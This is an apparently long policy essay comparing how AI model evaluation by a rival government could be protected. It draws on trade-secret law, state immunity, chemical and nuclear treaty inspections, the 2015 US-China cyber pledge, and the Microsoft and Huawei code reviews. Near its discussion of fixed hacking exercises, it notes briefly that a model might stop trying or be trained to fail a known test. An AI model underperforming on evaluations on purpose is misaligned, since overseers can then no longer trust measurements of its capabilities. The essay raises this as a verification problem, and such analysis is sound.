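US developers already give one foreign government access to their models, through testing by UK AISI. The British and American institutes agreed to cooperate in April 2024, and later that year they jointly tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

The American protections do not bind a foreign government's evaluator, because the Trade Secrets Act applies to US officials and Monsanto's claim rested on the US Constitution. British law offers partial substitutes. Its freedom-of-information law exempts information that someone gave the government in confidence, and a company can sue over a breach of that confidence. Britain has no close equivalent of the general US crime of leaking business secrets. The Official Secrets Act 1989 covers leaks about fields such as defence and intelligence, but it does not obviously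 cover a developer's training method.

The law is only part of why developers accept these weaker terms. An American company can hire lawyers in London and expect an English court to rule against the British government if the evidence supports it. The two countries also share intelligence routinely, so a US developer loses less if a British agency sees its model. Britain does have strong powers to compel companies. In 2025 Apple withdrew an encryption feature from British users after the government reportedly ordered it to provide access to encrypted data. The United States can object through ordinary diplomacy when that happens, and US officials did.

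### Suing the other side's government

Judgments in private cross-border suits are hard to collect, and a court may not hear a suit against a foreign government at all. Under the rule of state immunity, a state cannot be sued in another state's courts, with some exceptions. If a US developer lent an unreleased model to a Chinese government institute, and the institute passed the results to a Chinese company, the developer could sue the institute in a US court only if the case fitted an exception in the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976.

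The most useful exception covers commercial activity with a sufficient link to the United States. The Act directs courts to look at the nature of an activity and ignore its purpose. In *Republic of Argentina v. Weltover* (1992), the Supreme Court held that Argentina had acted commercially when it issued bonds to stabilise its currency, because private companies issue bonds too. The Court asked whether Argentina had acted like a private player in a market or like its regulator.

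By this standard, testing a model under an agreement looks commercial, because private organisations such as METR and Apollo also sign NDAs and run the same kinds of test. It would not matter if the institute's motive was to protect national security, or if it charged nothing. The institute could reply that it was helping the state decide which models to allow, which is a regulator's job. This argument would be stronger if the developer had submitted the model to obtain a licence, and weaker if the institute and the developer had negotiated access as equals.

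The outcome may also depend on what the developer alleges. A claim that the institute broke its NDA concerns a contract that any company could have signed. A claim that an intelligence service stole the information is much harder to bring. Elliott Broidy, an American businessman, accused Qatar of hacking his computers and spreading the contents, and his claims included trade-secret theft. In 2020 a federal appeals court held Qatar immune because private companies do not ordinarily engage in espionage. The exception therefore works better against a careless or greedy evaluator than against a spy, the defendant a US developer would worry about most.

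The developer must also show a link to the United States. The Court accepted that Argentina's missed payments, which were due in New York, had a direct effect there. A leak in Beijing that reduced a Californian company's profits is less certain to count, so a careful contract would require the institute to protect the information and return it in California.

China used to give foreign states almost complete immunity. Its Foreign State Immunity Law, in force since January 2024, allows suits over commercial activity that takes place in China or has a direct effect there. But in deciding whether an act is commercial, Chinese courts must consider its purpose as well as its nature. If CAISI tested a Chinese model and leaked the results, the US government could argue that it had tested the model for national-security reasons, and the court would have to consider that. The law also lets China give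 another state less immunity if that state gives China less, so a Chinese court might give the United States less immunity than the wording suggests.

A Chinese developer could instead sue in the Court of Federal Claims, but only if China lets Americans sue its government. China's law on state compensation applies a similar test to Americans with claims against the Chinese government.

The two governments could avoid most disputes over jurisdiction by waiving immunity in the testing agreement, which both countries' laws permit. A judgment could still be collected only if the losing government paid voluntarily or left commercial property where a court could seize it. In 2025 a federal judge awarded the state of Missouri more than $24 billion against China for hoarding protective equipment during the pandemic. Immunity did not block the case because an appeals court had classed the hoarding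 as commercial. China declined to take part in the case and rejected the judgment.

A Chinese evaluator might not count as the state. China deals with foreign AI safety institutes through the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that includes universities and research laboratories. Under the US Act, a separate organisation shares the state's immunity only if it is an organ of the state or the state owns a majority of it. A US developer that signed with a member outside that definition could sue that member like any other organisation, but could pursue only that member's assets.

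### Secrets inside the state

A developer can sue over a leak only if it knows about it. If an evaluator quietly passes a model's weaknesses to its own country's intelligence service, the leak may never become public. A promise to keep secrets therefore also has to cover the rest of the evaluator's government, and neither US nor Chinese law makes such a promise easy to give.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to protect any secrets they learn about that work. Intelligence agencies may ask for the help they need. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires organisations and individuals to cooperate when police or state security bodies collect data to protect national security or investigate crime. US powers overlap with these to some extent.

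| Law | What it requires | Stated limits | If the recipient refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, National Intelligence Law | Any organisation or citizen must help with intelligence work | Agencies must act lawfully, respect lawful rights and not leak trade secrets | A warning or up to 15 days' detention for obstruction, and prosecution in serious cases |
| China, Data Security Law | Organisations and individuals must cooperate with data collection | Security bodies need strict internal approval | A fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan for an organisation |
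| US, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act | Communications providers must help collect messages of foreigners abroad | A special court approves the yearly rules, but not each target | The court can order compliance and punish refusal; the provider may challenge the demand |
| US, CLOUD Act of 2018 | Service providers must hand over data they control, wherever they store it | The government still needs a warrant or other legal process | The provider can contest the demand in court |

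US officials read the Chinese laws as giving the government open-ended power. The Department of Homeland Security warned companies in December 2020 that Chinese law could force Chinese firms to give the government data, including foreigners' data. But Li Keqiang, then China's premier, had told reporters in 2019 that asking Chinese companies to spy on other countries would be inconsistent with Chinese law, and that China had not done so and would not.

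The law's wording partly supports both sides. The duty to help is extremely broad and requires secrecy, so an institute that handed over a model's test results could not tell the developer. But the duty covers only lawful intelligence work, and the law does not expressly require companies to plant spying tools or collect information abroad. The dispute over wording probably matters less than the lack of an independent court where a Chinese institute could contest a demand. There is no well-known case of a Chinese organisation publicly refusing the country's security services and winning.

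Chinese officials point in return to American surveillance. Documents leaked in 2013 by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described how the NSA collected data from American internet companies and broke into Huawei's systems. Since 2014, US policy has barred agencies from collecting foreign trade secrets to give American companies a competitive advantage, but it allows them to collect business information for national-security purposes. That distinction would do little to reassure a Chinese developer, since the US government treats advanced AI as a national-security matter.

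American companies can fight such demands, and some have. Yahoo went to a secret court to challenge a demand made under a forerunner of Section 702, and lost in 2008 after the government had threatened it with a fine of $250,000 a day. In 2016 Apple publicly resisted an order to help unlock a dead gunman's phone, and the government dropped the request after finding another way in. Companies' ability to resist is a real difference from China, but it protects them from their government. CAISI is part of the government, so the NSA would not need to compel it to do anything.

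The ties have become closer in 2026. The NSA's director now decides which models the June order covers. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited The Information in reporting a plan for three senior CAISI officials to work under the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. The Associated Press reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the new body that coordinates federal AI policy. For an American developer, these moves could make testing more competent but less independent. A Chinese developer would see an evaluator whose results go to the officials who run spying on China.

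Neither government is likely to meet the earlier condition for keeping a promise. A leak is unlikely to be traced when the recipient is an intelligence agency, and a court is even less likely to make the evaluator pay for it. The remaining incentive is the value of future access, but a government may prefer one good look at a rival's best model to years of cooperation, especially if it expects relations to get worse.

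A private evaluator would help a Chinese developer more than a US one. A Chinese developer could work with METR, which is outside the US government and could refuse an informal request from the NSA, though it could not ignore a court order. A US developer would gain much less from a private Chinese evaluator, because the duty to assist intelligence work covers every organisation in China.

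## What do rival states use in place of contracts and courts?

A developer cannot rely on any court to protect a secret it has shown to a rival government. Governments have the same problem with each other, yet many let foreign inspectors into chemical plants and nuclear sites. They do so under treaties with rough equivalents of the nondisclosure agreement, prepublication review and the court, and they expect to keep dealing with each other for a long time.

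The most developed example is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans countries from making, stockpiling or using chemical weapons. According to a Commerce Department notice, *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, the United States ratified it on 25 April 1997, four days before it took effect. China also ratified it on 25 April. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to check what members have declared, including at private factories that make ordinary products from chemicals that could also be used in weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does similar work on nuclear material.

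### Promises of silence

The Convention's secrecy rules are in the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*. The annex is as binding as the main treaty, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. Information is confidential if a member marks it so, and the OPCW's Director-General can add information whose disclosure would harm the member or the Convention's work. Apart from general reports and disclosures that the Convention requires, the organisation may release information about a member only with that member's express consent.

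Every employee of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons signs a personal secrecy agreement that covers their employment and the five years after it. A wider rule with no end date forbids inspectors to tell any outside person, organisation or state, including their own government, what they learned about a member state.

The annex also limits what inspectors learn. They may request only what they need, and they may not record things they notice by accident that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. Plans and photographs needed for only one plant can stay locked up there. The OPCW must give a member at least 30 days' notice before it clears an employee to see that member's confidential information. Under the OPCW's *Confidentiality Supplement* (2008), staff judge how sensitive a document is partly by how much its disclosure could damage a company and how much it could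 benefit someone else.

The IAEA has a shorter secrecy clause in its standard text for agreements with states, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153). The agency must take every precaution to protect industrial secrets and may share what it learns only with those of its staff and governors who need it for their work. If a state considers a plant's design especially sensitive, it can require the IAEA to examine the drawings on the state's premises instead of handing them over, which is a form of structured access.

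The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the United States or China to accept these inspections, because it recognises both as nuclear-weapon states. Both have volunteered some civilian sites for inspection, under agreements that took effect in 1980 for the United States and 1989 for China.

Promises like these have not always held. In the 1990s a United Nations commission searched Iraq for banned weapons, and in January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's operations to eavesdrop on Iraqi security communications. In 2018 Dutch officials caught four Russian intelligence officers with hacking equipment in a car parked beside the OPCW's headquarters. A state that opens a plant to inspectors therefore has to worry that they will spy on it or that another state's spies will steal the information they collect.

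The OPCW's best-known leak was of internal documents, made public in 2019, in which inspectors questioned its findings on an alleged chlorine attack in the Syrian town of Douma. An investigation concluded in 2020 that two former inspectors had broken their secrecy obligations. The Director-General said that they were not whistleblowers, while their supporters accused the organisation of suppressing dissent. Whoever was right, the rules that protect members' secrets had also kept a disagreement about the evidence from the public. METR's critics and defenders have a similar but milder dispute over redactions.

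Allies use security-of-information agreements instead. The United States has signed them with many countries, including Britain, Japan and South Korea. Each side promises to protect the other's classified material about as well as the owner would, to use it only for the agreed purpose, and to pass it to no third country without permission. They usually also agree to report losses and to let each other check their safeguards. They negotiate any disputes, and the agreements commonly rule out going to court.

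These agreements last as long as both sides want to keep receiving secrets. In August 2019, during a trade dispute, South Korea announced it would end its agreement with Japan. It suspended that decision in November, hours before the agreement would have expired. The United States and China have no publicly known agreement of this kind.

### What the inspected side may cover or cut

Besides requiring inspectors to keep secrets, a treaty can limit what they see. Under managed access, they see enough to check compliance while the inspected party shields unrelated secrets. The Convention's fullest rules on managed access apply to challenge inspections, in which one member accuses another of a violation and the OPCW sends a team at short notice.

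The Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification* reproduces those rules. The inspected state may remove papers from offices, cover equipment and log off its computers. It may ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings to visit rather than see them all, and in exceptional cases it may let only one inspector into part of the site. It may also restrict chemical tests to whether listed chemicals, or the products they break down into, are present. Inspectors' instruments can compare a sample with a database of relevant chemicals and display only the matches, without showing the plant's recipe.

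A state that covers an object during an inspection has to make every reasonable effort to show in another way that the object is irrelevant. It might lift part of the cover, or let the team look into a room from the doorway. It may not use managed access to hide a violation. The inspectors' report must assess how much access they received and whether it was enough to do their job. Transluce's right to say publicly what OpenAI declined to show it has the same purpose.

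In routine inspections, the inspected side also keeps some control over what inspectors take away. Under the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site), the inspected side's staff take the photographs that inspectors request, and each side keeps a copy. They normally take the samples too, and may keep part of each. Inspectors interview employees in front of officials from the inspected state, who can object to a question as irrelevant. If the inspection team's leader disagrees, the officials receive the question in writing, and the team can note any refusal in its report. In October 2026, METR asked developers for private interviews, which is more access to employees than the Convention gives inspectors.

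The closest match to prepublication review is the procedure that follows a challenge inspection. The inspected state receives a draft report within 20 days and can identify confidential passages unrelated to chemical weapons that it wants to keep inside the OPCW. OPCW staff decide whether to accept its proposals, but they should adopt them "wherever possible". The final report is due 30 days after the inspection.

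A state inspected by the OPCW can ask for material to be cut from the report but cannot veto it, and on paper it has less control than OpenAI had over METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. The state can accept this because the readers are other governments. After a routine inspection, its comments go into an annex to the report, and the whole document stays confidential. The public learns much less from an OPCW inspection than from most METR evaluations.

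It is hard to know how well managed access would work in a serious dispute, because in the Convention's first 25 years no member requested a challenge inspection and governments tested the rules mainly in practice exercises.

### Where a state can complain

If an inspector leaks a secret, the OPCW's Director-General must investigate and can discipline or dismiss the inspector. Taking the inspector to court is harder because inspectors have the same immunity as diplomats. The Director-General may waive this immunity if it would obstruct justice and if waiving it would not harm the Convention's work. The OPCW annex also provides for a waiver after a serious breach of confidentiality. A waiver achieves little if the inspector has gone home and that country does not want to prosecute.

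Under the same annex, the OPCW is not liable for breaches of confidentiality by its staff. A company that loses a secret process this way cannot recover its losses from the OPCW, so it is worse off than the developer in the London example, which could sue the evaluator and recover as much as the evaluator could pay.

A government with a confidentiality complaint against the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can take it to a special commission appointed by the member states. The OPCW's Preparatory Commission was already working on rules for this disputes commission before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. There is no public record of the disputes commission hearing a case.

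The IAEA standard text comes closer to a court. If talks fail, either side can demand arbitration. Each side names one arbitrator, and those two choose a third. If one side has not named an arbitrator within 30 days, the other can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to appoint one. The decision is binding, but a state cannot use arbitration to contest an IAEA finding that the agency is unable to rule out a diversion of nuclear material to weapons.

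The International Court of Justice, the UN's court in The Hague, hears only cases between states, so a company would need its government to bring a claim. The court can hear a case only if both states have accepted its authority, either generally, in a particular treaty or for that one dispute. Disputes under the Chemical Weapons Convention go to the court only if both sides agree.

Neither the United States nor China accepts the general authority of the International Court of Justice. The United States accepted it in 1946, with reservations. Nicaragua later sued over American support for rebels, and after the judges decided they could hear the case, the United States stopped taking part and announced in October 1985 that it was withdrawing its general acceptance. It lost in 1986 and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. The People's Republic of China declared in 1972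 that it did not recognise the previous Chinese government's acceptance, and it has made none of its own. When the Philippines took a dispute over the South China Sea to a separate tribunal, China did not take part and rejected the 2016 ruling.

The United States and China have both ignored international judges in disputes that mattered to them, and both could do so without serious consequences. If a developer's government won a case over a stolen model, the developer might get nothing beyond the judgment.

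### A government that pays for the inspector's leak

American chemical companies had worried that inspections would expose their trade secrets. Since the OPCW would not be liable for leaks, Congress made the US government liable. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 (its liability rules are in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*) lets a company claim compensation from the government if an inspector's actions deprive it of property. The law treats those actions as if the United States had carried them out for a public purpose, and the government may not plead immunity. A foreign inspector's leak can therefore lead to the same kind of claim that Monsanto brought against the Environmental Protection Agency.

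Suppose an inspector visits a factory in Ohio, and two years later a company in his home country starts selling a product made with the factory's secret process. The Ohio company notifies the State Department, which has a year to seek redress through diplomacy or other means. After that, the claim can go ahead in the Court of Federal Claims. The company must make an initial case that an inspector disclosed or took its information without authorisation. The court considers, among other things, how valuable the information was, how easily others could get it, and whether the technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection.

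If the company does this, the government has to disprove the claim. This rule favors the company, because a leak is usually the hardest part to prove.

After paying, the United States tries to recover the money. The Attorney General can sue the inspector's country if it directed the leak and refuses to reimburse the Treasury. The inspector faces sanctions for at least ten years, as does any foreign company that knowingly encouraged the disclosure. A country that knowingly encouraged it faces at least five years of sanctions on arms sales, export licences, loans and aircraft landing rights. The president can waive sanctions on a country for national security reasons, and full repayment can end them early. The injured company may also sue any foreign company that obtained its secret.

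The threat of these sanctions against China is weaker than it looks because some would take away nothing that China still has. The United States has barred arms exports to China since 1989 and already restricts many sales of advanced technology.

Other parts of the law protect companies before anything leaks. The U.S. Code's *Confidentiality of information* exempts confidential business information obtained under the Convention from freedom-of-information requests, with limited exceptions. Congress also let the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, and the United States does not allow samples to leave the country for analysis. Both limits are hard to reconcile with a treaty that gives inspectors access to declared sites and provides for testing at outside laboratories. The United States would probably dislike the same limits if China adopted them.

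There is no well-known case of a company winning compensation under the 1998 law. The law is useful because an inspected company has to trust only its own government, which promises to pay if the foreign inspector cheats. But it covers only inspections under the Convention, so a US developer that lent a model to a Chinese evaluator could not claim under it. China has no well-known equivalent.

### Reciprocity and reputation

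Repeated dealings should work better between states than the other supports do, because they require no judge. The simplest form is reciprocity, in which each side treats the other as the other has treated it. In July 2020 the United States ordered China to close its consulate in Houston, which it accused of being a centre for spying and research theft. Three days later China ordered the United States to close its consulate in Chengdu.

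Reciprocity protects a secret only if both sides have something similar at risk. Two countries with comparable chemical industries have similar reasons to stop their inspectors from leaking secrets. If one side's secrets are much more valuable, the other side gains more from a leak than it loses from retaliation.

Treaties also let states refuse particular inspectors, much as a company can choose not to invite an evaluator back. The OPCW sends each member the names and nationalities of proposed inspectors, and a member can reject any of them within 30 days without giving a reason. A member can withdraw its acceptance later, but it cannot remove someone from a team after learning that the team is coming. Nationals of the accusing and accused countries cannot serve on a challenge inspection.

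If a state refuses an inspector, the OPCW proposes someone else, so the state can exclude a particular person without ending the inspections. An AI developer that drops an evaluator, by contrast, may face no outside scrutiny. If a state refuses so many people that inspections suffer, the Director-General takes the matter to the OPCW's Executive Council. The IAEA has a similar rule, which Iran exploited in 2023 by withdrawing its acceptance of several of the agency's most experienced inspectors there. The agency's head condemned the move as disproportionate.

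A state that cheats one country could also lose agreements with others, because its reputation suffers. Robert Keohane, a political scientist, argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that governments keep inconvenient agreements partly because a reputation for reliability helps them make valuable agreements later. International organisations strengthen this incentive by recording who has complied. The legal scholar Andrew Guzman developed the idea in *How International Law Works* (2008), which explains compliance by reputation, reciprocity and retaliation. In his account, a state's reputation is other states' estimate of how likely it is to keep its commitments.

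George Downs and Michael Jones argued in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (2002) that a state has separate reputations for different kinds of agreements. When a state breaks a promise, other governments consider why before they decide what the breach means for its other agreements. A country that breaks an environmental treaty because compliance became expensive has shown little about whether it would defend an ally. In the 1990s the United States fell more than a billion dollars behind on its UN dues, and its allies did not conclude that it would abandon NATO.

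Under the earlier condition for keeping a promise, whether a state cheats can depend on how many of its agreements a breach would damage. Suppose there is no court, victims trace one breach in ten, and the state is as patient as the evaluator in the earlier table. Each damaged agreement worth 1 per period then adds 0.9 to the expected loss from cheating. If a breach damages ten such agreements, the expected loss is 9, and a state that could gain 3 by cheating keeps its word. If it damages only two, the expected loss is 1.8, and the state cheats.

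Guzman accepted that a state's reputations are partly separate, so he disagrees with Downs and Jones about how far the damage from a violation spreads. US–China relations fit Downs and Jones's view better. The State Department has questioned China's compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention in its arms control reports, and US officials have accused China of large-scale theft of commercial secrets, but both countries still take part in OPCW inspections and negotiate on trade. Each seems to judge the other agreement by agreement. A Chinese institute's good record on chemical inspections would therefore do little to reassure an American AI developer, and a leak by that institute might not hurt China much elsewhere.

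| Support | Counterpart between states | What enforces it | Do the US and China both take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nondisclosure agreement | Secrecy rules of the OPCW and IAEA; security-of-information agreements between allies | Staff discipline, waiver of immunity, and for allies the threat of receiving no more secrets | Yes in the OPCW; at selected civilian sites for the IAEA; no known agreement with each other |
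| Prepublication review | Managed access, limits on records, and a right to request cuts | Negotiation on the spot and a report on how far the state cooperated | Yes, but no challenge inspection took place in the first 25 years |
| Courts | OPCW confidentiality commission, IAEA arbitration and the International Court of Justice; compensation at home under the 1998 law | Mostly the losing state's willingness to comply; the US Treasury for the 1998 law | Both belong to the OPCW; neither accepts the International Court's general authority; only the US has the 1998 law |
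| Repeated dealings | Reciprocity, refusal of named inspectors and reputation | Retaliation and the loss of future agreements | Yes |

### The promise of September 2015

The United States and China tested the approach in the last row of the table when they made a promise about trade secrets with no inspectors or court to enforce it. In May 2014 US prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. In April 2015 President Obama authorized sanctions against foreign hackers, and that summer his officials were reportedly preparing to use them against Chinese companies. President Xi arrived in Washington in September.

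According to *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (White House, 2015), the two governments promised not to steal trade secrets or other intellectual property by hacking, or "knowingly support" such theft, in order to give businesses a competitive edge. They also set up a hotline and a ministerial dialogue that was due to meet twice a year. The dialogue was to review how quickly and how well each side answered the other's requests for help with malicious hacking, but nobody had the job of deciding whether a government had broken the promise.

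Rennack and Theohary's *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*, an analysis for the US Congress, described the two countries as having agreed "in principle". The two presidents also worded the agreement differently at their joint appearance, according to The American Presidency Project's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015). Obama limited the promise to theft "for commercial advantage". Xi, speaking through an interpreter, said that neither government would engage in online theft of intellectual property, and mentioned no motive. Xi's version is broader, but Obama had never agreed to it, and Xi may have been summarising.

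The written version covers only theft through computers, so it does not cover a bribed employee or an official who passes on what he learned during an authorised visit. It also covers only theft meant to help businesses, so a spy agency that stole an AI model to assess a military threat could say that it had kept the promise. Even perfect compliance would not have protected a developer from the main things it would fear from a rival government's evaluator.

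Obama asked at the news conference whether words would be "followed by actions". He warned that he could sanction individuals and organisations if the United States had proof they attacked American companies. China publicly denied responsibility for the hacking, but US officials thought their Chinese counterparts had begun to take the problem more seriously, according to KSL's *Obama, China's Xi agree to curb economic cyberspying*. Shortly before the visit, Chinese police had reportedly arrested several hackers at the request of the United States.

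The early evidence on compliance was mixed. CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported in October 2015 that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into at least seven US technology and pharmaceutical companies in the three weeks after the agreement, starting the next day. FireEye, another security company, reported in June 2016 that successful break-ins by groups it linked to China had fallen from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye suggested several causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the military and the American criminal charges.

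The figures also don't show whether thefts fell or were better hidden. Some of the hacking reportedly moved from China's military to its civilian intelligence service, whose hackers were more careful.

By 2018 the US government had concluded that China was violating their 2015 agreement. In November, Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said China had gone well beyond its limits, though he also said attacks had fallen dramatically since 2015. In December, prosecutors charged two men with a long hacking campaign against technology companies and linked them to China's Ministry of State Security. The Justice Department said the campaign violated the agreement. China's foreign ministry called the accusations fabricated.

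China has made similar accusations. Its national cyber emergency centre said in December 2024 that a US intelligence agency had broken into a materials research institute and a large technology company and stolen commercial secrets. Outsiders can verify very little of this. US prosecutors at least published detailed charges, but the accused never came to court to contest them.

The dialogue met three times under Obama. In 2017 the Trump administration replaced it with a new one, which soon lapsed. In 2018 the administration cited Chinese hacking among its reasons for tariffs on Chinese goods, and China imposed tariffs in return.

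The promise still helped by giving both governments a shared definition of what was forbidden. Within weeks, Britain and the other members of the G20 group of large economies had endorsed the same rule. Most plausibly, the threat of sanctions and the exposure of Chinese hackers reduced the thefts for a while, and the promise gave Xi a dignified way to respond. When the relationship worsened, the two governments had no procedure for establishing a breach and no penalty that both accepted.

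### Inspectors check, evaluators explore

OPCW inspections resemble AI evaluation least in what the outsider is trying to find out. An inspector checks whether a declaration of what the plant makes is true. That depends on a limited set of facts, so the plant can cover everything else.

The IAEA's question is even more exact. Its inspectors compare the nuclear material a plant should have with the material it does have:

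unaccounted for = (opening stock + received − sent out) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 400 kilograms of plutonium, receives 60 and sends out 50. It should have 410 kilograms, but inspectors find 409. If the measurements could be wrong by two kilograms, the missing kilogram may be a measurement error. It is also well below the eight kilograms that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb. The inspectors can report the result and its margin of error without learning how the plant works.

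An evaluator has no equivalent of the opening stock, because nobody has a complete list of what a new model can do. Some of the most important findings are abilities the developer did not know about, so a rule against recording unexpected discoveries would prevent the evaluator from doing its job. The developer also can't cover the irrelevant parts of the model, since the same weights that help an engineer fix a program can also be used to find a way to attack it.

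The results of an AI test are also more useful to a rival than those of a chemical weapons inspection. A report that a factory contains no nerve agent gives a foreign government nothing to exploit, but any intelligence service could use a report that an unreleased model can break into a certain kind of network, especially if it describes how testers brought out that ability. The United States and China have both given up chemical weapons, so inspectors should find no legitimate advantage to expose. But neither country has given up hacking or advanced AI, so an evaluator from one could be measuring a lawful advantage of the other.

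*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how the two governments might evaluate each other's models. Sealed areas of computer chips could help confirm that the tester has the right model and protect both sides' secrets, though existing chips may not withstand an attack by a powerful state. Effective testing would still be hard because the science of evaluation is young.

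They are more hopeful about questions like those that treaty inspectors answer. International inspectors could visit data centres, count the AI chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. This requires a lot of access but little new technology, and both governments can check the count. Treaty inspections are therefore a better guide to monitoring AI hardware than to testing models.

The two governments could try to make model testing more like a chemical test by agreeing on a fixed set of hacking exercises and letting the evaluator report only whether the model passed a certain score. This would protect the developer's methods and most of the model's answers. But a low score would prove less than a negative chemical test. A negative result from a good instrument shows that a sample contains no nerve agent above a known concentration, while a model may fail an exercise because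 it received poor instructions or stopped trying. The developer would also know in advance what kind of exercise to expect, and could train the model to fail it.

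## Have companies opened their secrets to the rival government before?

Companies have let a distrustful foreign government near valuable secrets without the kind of inspection treaty that governments spend years negotiating, usually because they wanted something only that government could give. Microsoft showed China the Windows source code, and American manufacturers sent satellites to Chinese launch sites. In the other direction, Huawei let engineers with British security clearance examine its equipment, and Chinese accounting firms opened their files to American inspectors.

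### Microsoft shows China the code for Windows

Companies usually sell software in a form that computers can run but people can't easily read. Source code is the readable version that programmers write. Someone who has it can look for a backdoor, meaning a hidden way in, and can find accidental flaws more easily.

By the late 1990s, Chinese security officials worried that Windows might be spying on the government offices and military units that used it. Beijing's city government had begun installing Linux, a free operating system whose source code anyone can read. Craig Mundie, a senior Microsoft executive, opened talks with Chinese security officials to convince them that Windows was not a tool of the US government (Kirkpatrick, *How Microsoft conquered China*, 2007). In January 2003 Microsoft launched its Government Security Program, which let governments read Windows source code. Many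 observers saw it as an attempt to slow the spread of open-source software among governments (Redmond Channel Partner, *Microsoft Opens Source Code to Some Governments*, 2003).

China joined Microsoft's source-code programme in February through the China Information Technology Security Certification Center (CNITSEC), which tests and certifies security products. Microsoft let examiners read the code free of charge over a secure online connection with a smart card, subject to licence restrictions (Microsoft, 2003). OODA Loop reports that Microsoft's chairman, Bill Gates, told reporters the programme covered "100 percent of the source code of Windows" and brought in no revenue.

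That September CNITSEC opened a review laboratory in Beijing and wrote its rules. According to Microsoft's *China Information Technology Security Certification Center Source Code Review Lab Opened* (2003), seven other organisations signed up to use it, including two ministry research institutes and Topsec, a Chinese security company. Under the programme's general terms, set out in Microsoft's *Program Overview*, an agency that sponsors others takes responsibility for whether they keep to the contract. Microsoft therefore relied on CNITSEC, a Chinese state body, to control the other Chinese readers in a laboratory that CNITSEC ran.

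In 2009 US diplomats warned Washington about this arrangement in a cable that WikiLeaks later published. They wrote that Topsec had employed a well-known hacker and that CNITSEC had recruited hackers for state-funded research into network attacks. The Register's *Chinese hackers 'slurped 50 MB of US gov email'* (2010) quotes Microsoft's reply that participants reviewed the code in a managed and audited environment. Those controls address copying, but an examiner can notice a flaw without copying anything. In testimony to a commission that advises Congress on China, Kozy (2022) identified CNITSEC as a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. No public evidence links a particular attack to the code reviews.

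Microsoft had more control in the second version of the arrangement. It opened a Transparency Center in Beijing in 2016, after similar centres in the United States and Belgium. Examiners could visit for one day to two weeks. They worked on a private network of eight computers and could bring their own tools only if Microsoft approved them, according to Microsoft's *Transparency Centers*. They could also compare the programs in the centre with the ones on sale. AI evaluators usually have no equivalent way to check that the model they test is the one the public will get.

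Microsoft wanted to decide for itself what to show. Fortune (2017) reports that in December 2016 the company joined IBM and Intel in criticising a Chinese bill that would have forced foreign companies to share their code with government inspectors.

Microsoft's gains are hard to separate from its other efforts in China. Kirkpatrick estimated that its Chinese sales had tripled since 2004 and would exceed $700 million in 2007, about 1.5% of its global sales. But he gave much of the credit to very low prices, tolerance of piracy and a research laboratory in Beijing. China's share of sales was still 1.5% in 2024, according to CTech's *Microsoft once saw China as unthinkable to leave*.

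China never trusted Windows. Since 2017 its procurement rules have favoured "safe and reliable" technology, and Microsoft has said that no foreign operating system meets them. Microsoft confirmed in 2025 that it had long since retired its Chinese centres and that nobody had visited one since 2019. In August 2026 the Ministry of State Security told some state bodies to remove a version of Windows 10 that a joint venture had made for the Chinese government. ChinaTechNews' *China removes Microsoft Windows at state users ahead of plan* (2026) reports that the order came months ahead of schedule and that people familiar with it cited data security.

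Microsoft had more trouble with a separate programme that gave security companies early warning of flaws in its products. It shared this information under contract with at least a dozen Chinese companies. In 2012 it accused one of them, Hangzhou DPtech, of breaking a nondisclosure agreement by revealing a major Windows flaw. In 2021 it suspected at least two more Chinese partners of leaking information before a worldwide hacking campaign.

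Claims Journal (2025) explains that a Chinese law of the same year requires companies and researchers to report flaws to a ministry within 48 hours. After hackers broke into more than 400 organisations through another Microsoft product in 2025, the company investigated a possible leak from the programme but did not publish a conclusion. It stopped sending partners in countries with such laws the code that demonstrates a flaw, and now gives them only a general description when the repair is ready. A contract could not guarantee that a partner would keep a flaw secret if its government required it to report the flaw.

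### Huawei pays the people who examine it

Huawei's equipment carries phone calls and data on British networks. The British government feared that China could use the equipment to spy on those networks or shut them down. In November 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the government. The centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary and met government standards for a secure facility, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report 2015* (2015).

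The engineers at Banbury were Huawei employees with British security clearance. They read Huawei's source code and tested its equipment, then reported problems to the company and to the British authorities. This arrangement let Huawei keep its code among its own staff while the government relied on people it had vetted. Its weakness was that Huawei paid the examiners, which a parliamentary committee criticised in 2013. In 2014 the government set up an oversight board that included Huawei staff and was led by a senior official from GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency.

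Auditors from Ernst & Young checked each year whether the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters. They had no major concern in the sixth year, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*. The board's findings support the auditors' conclusion, since they severely criticised Huawei, which funded the centre.

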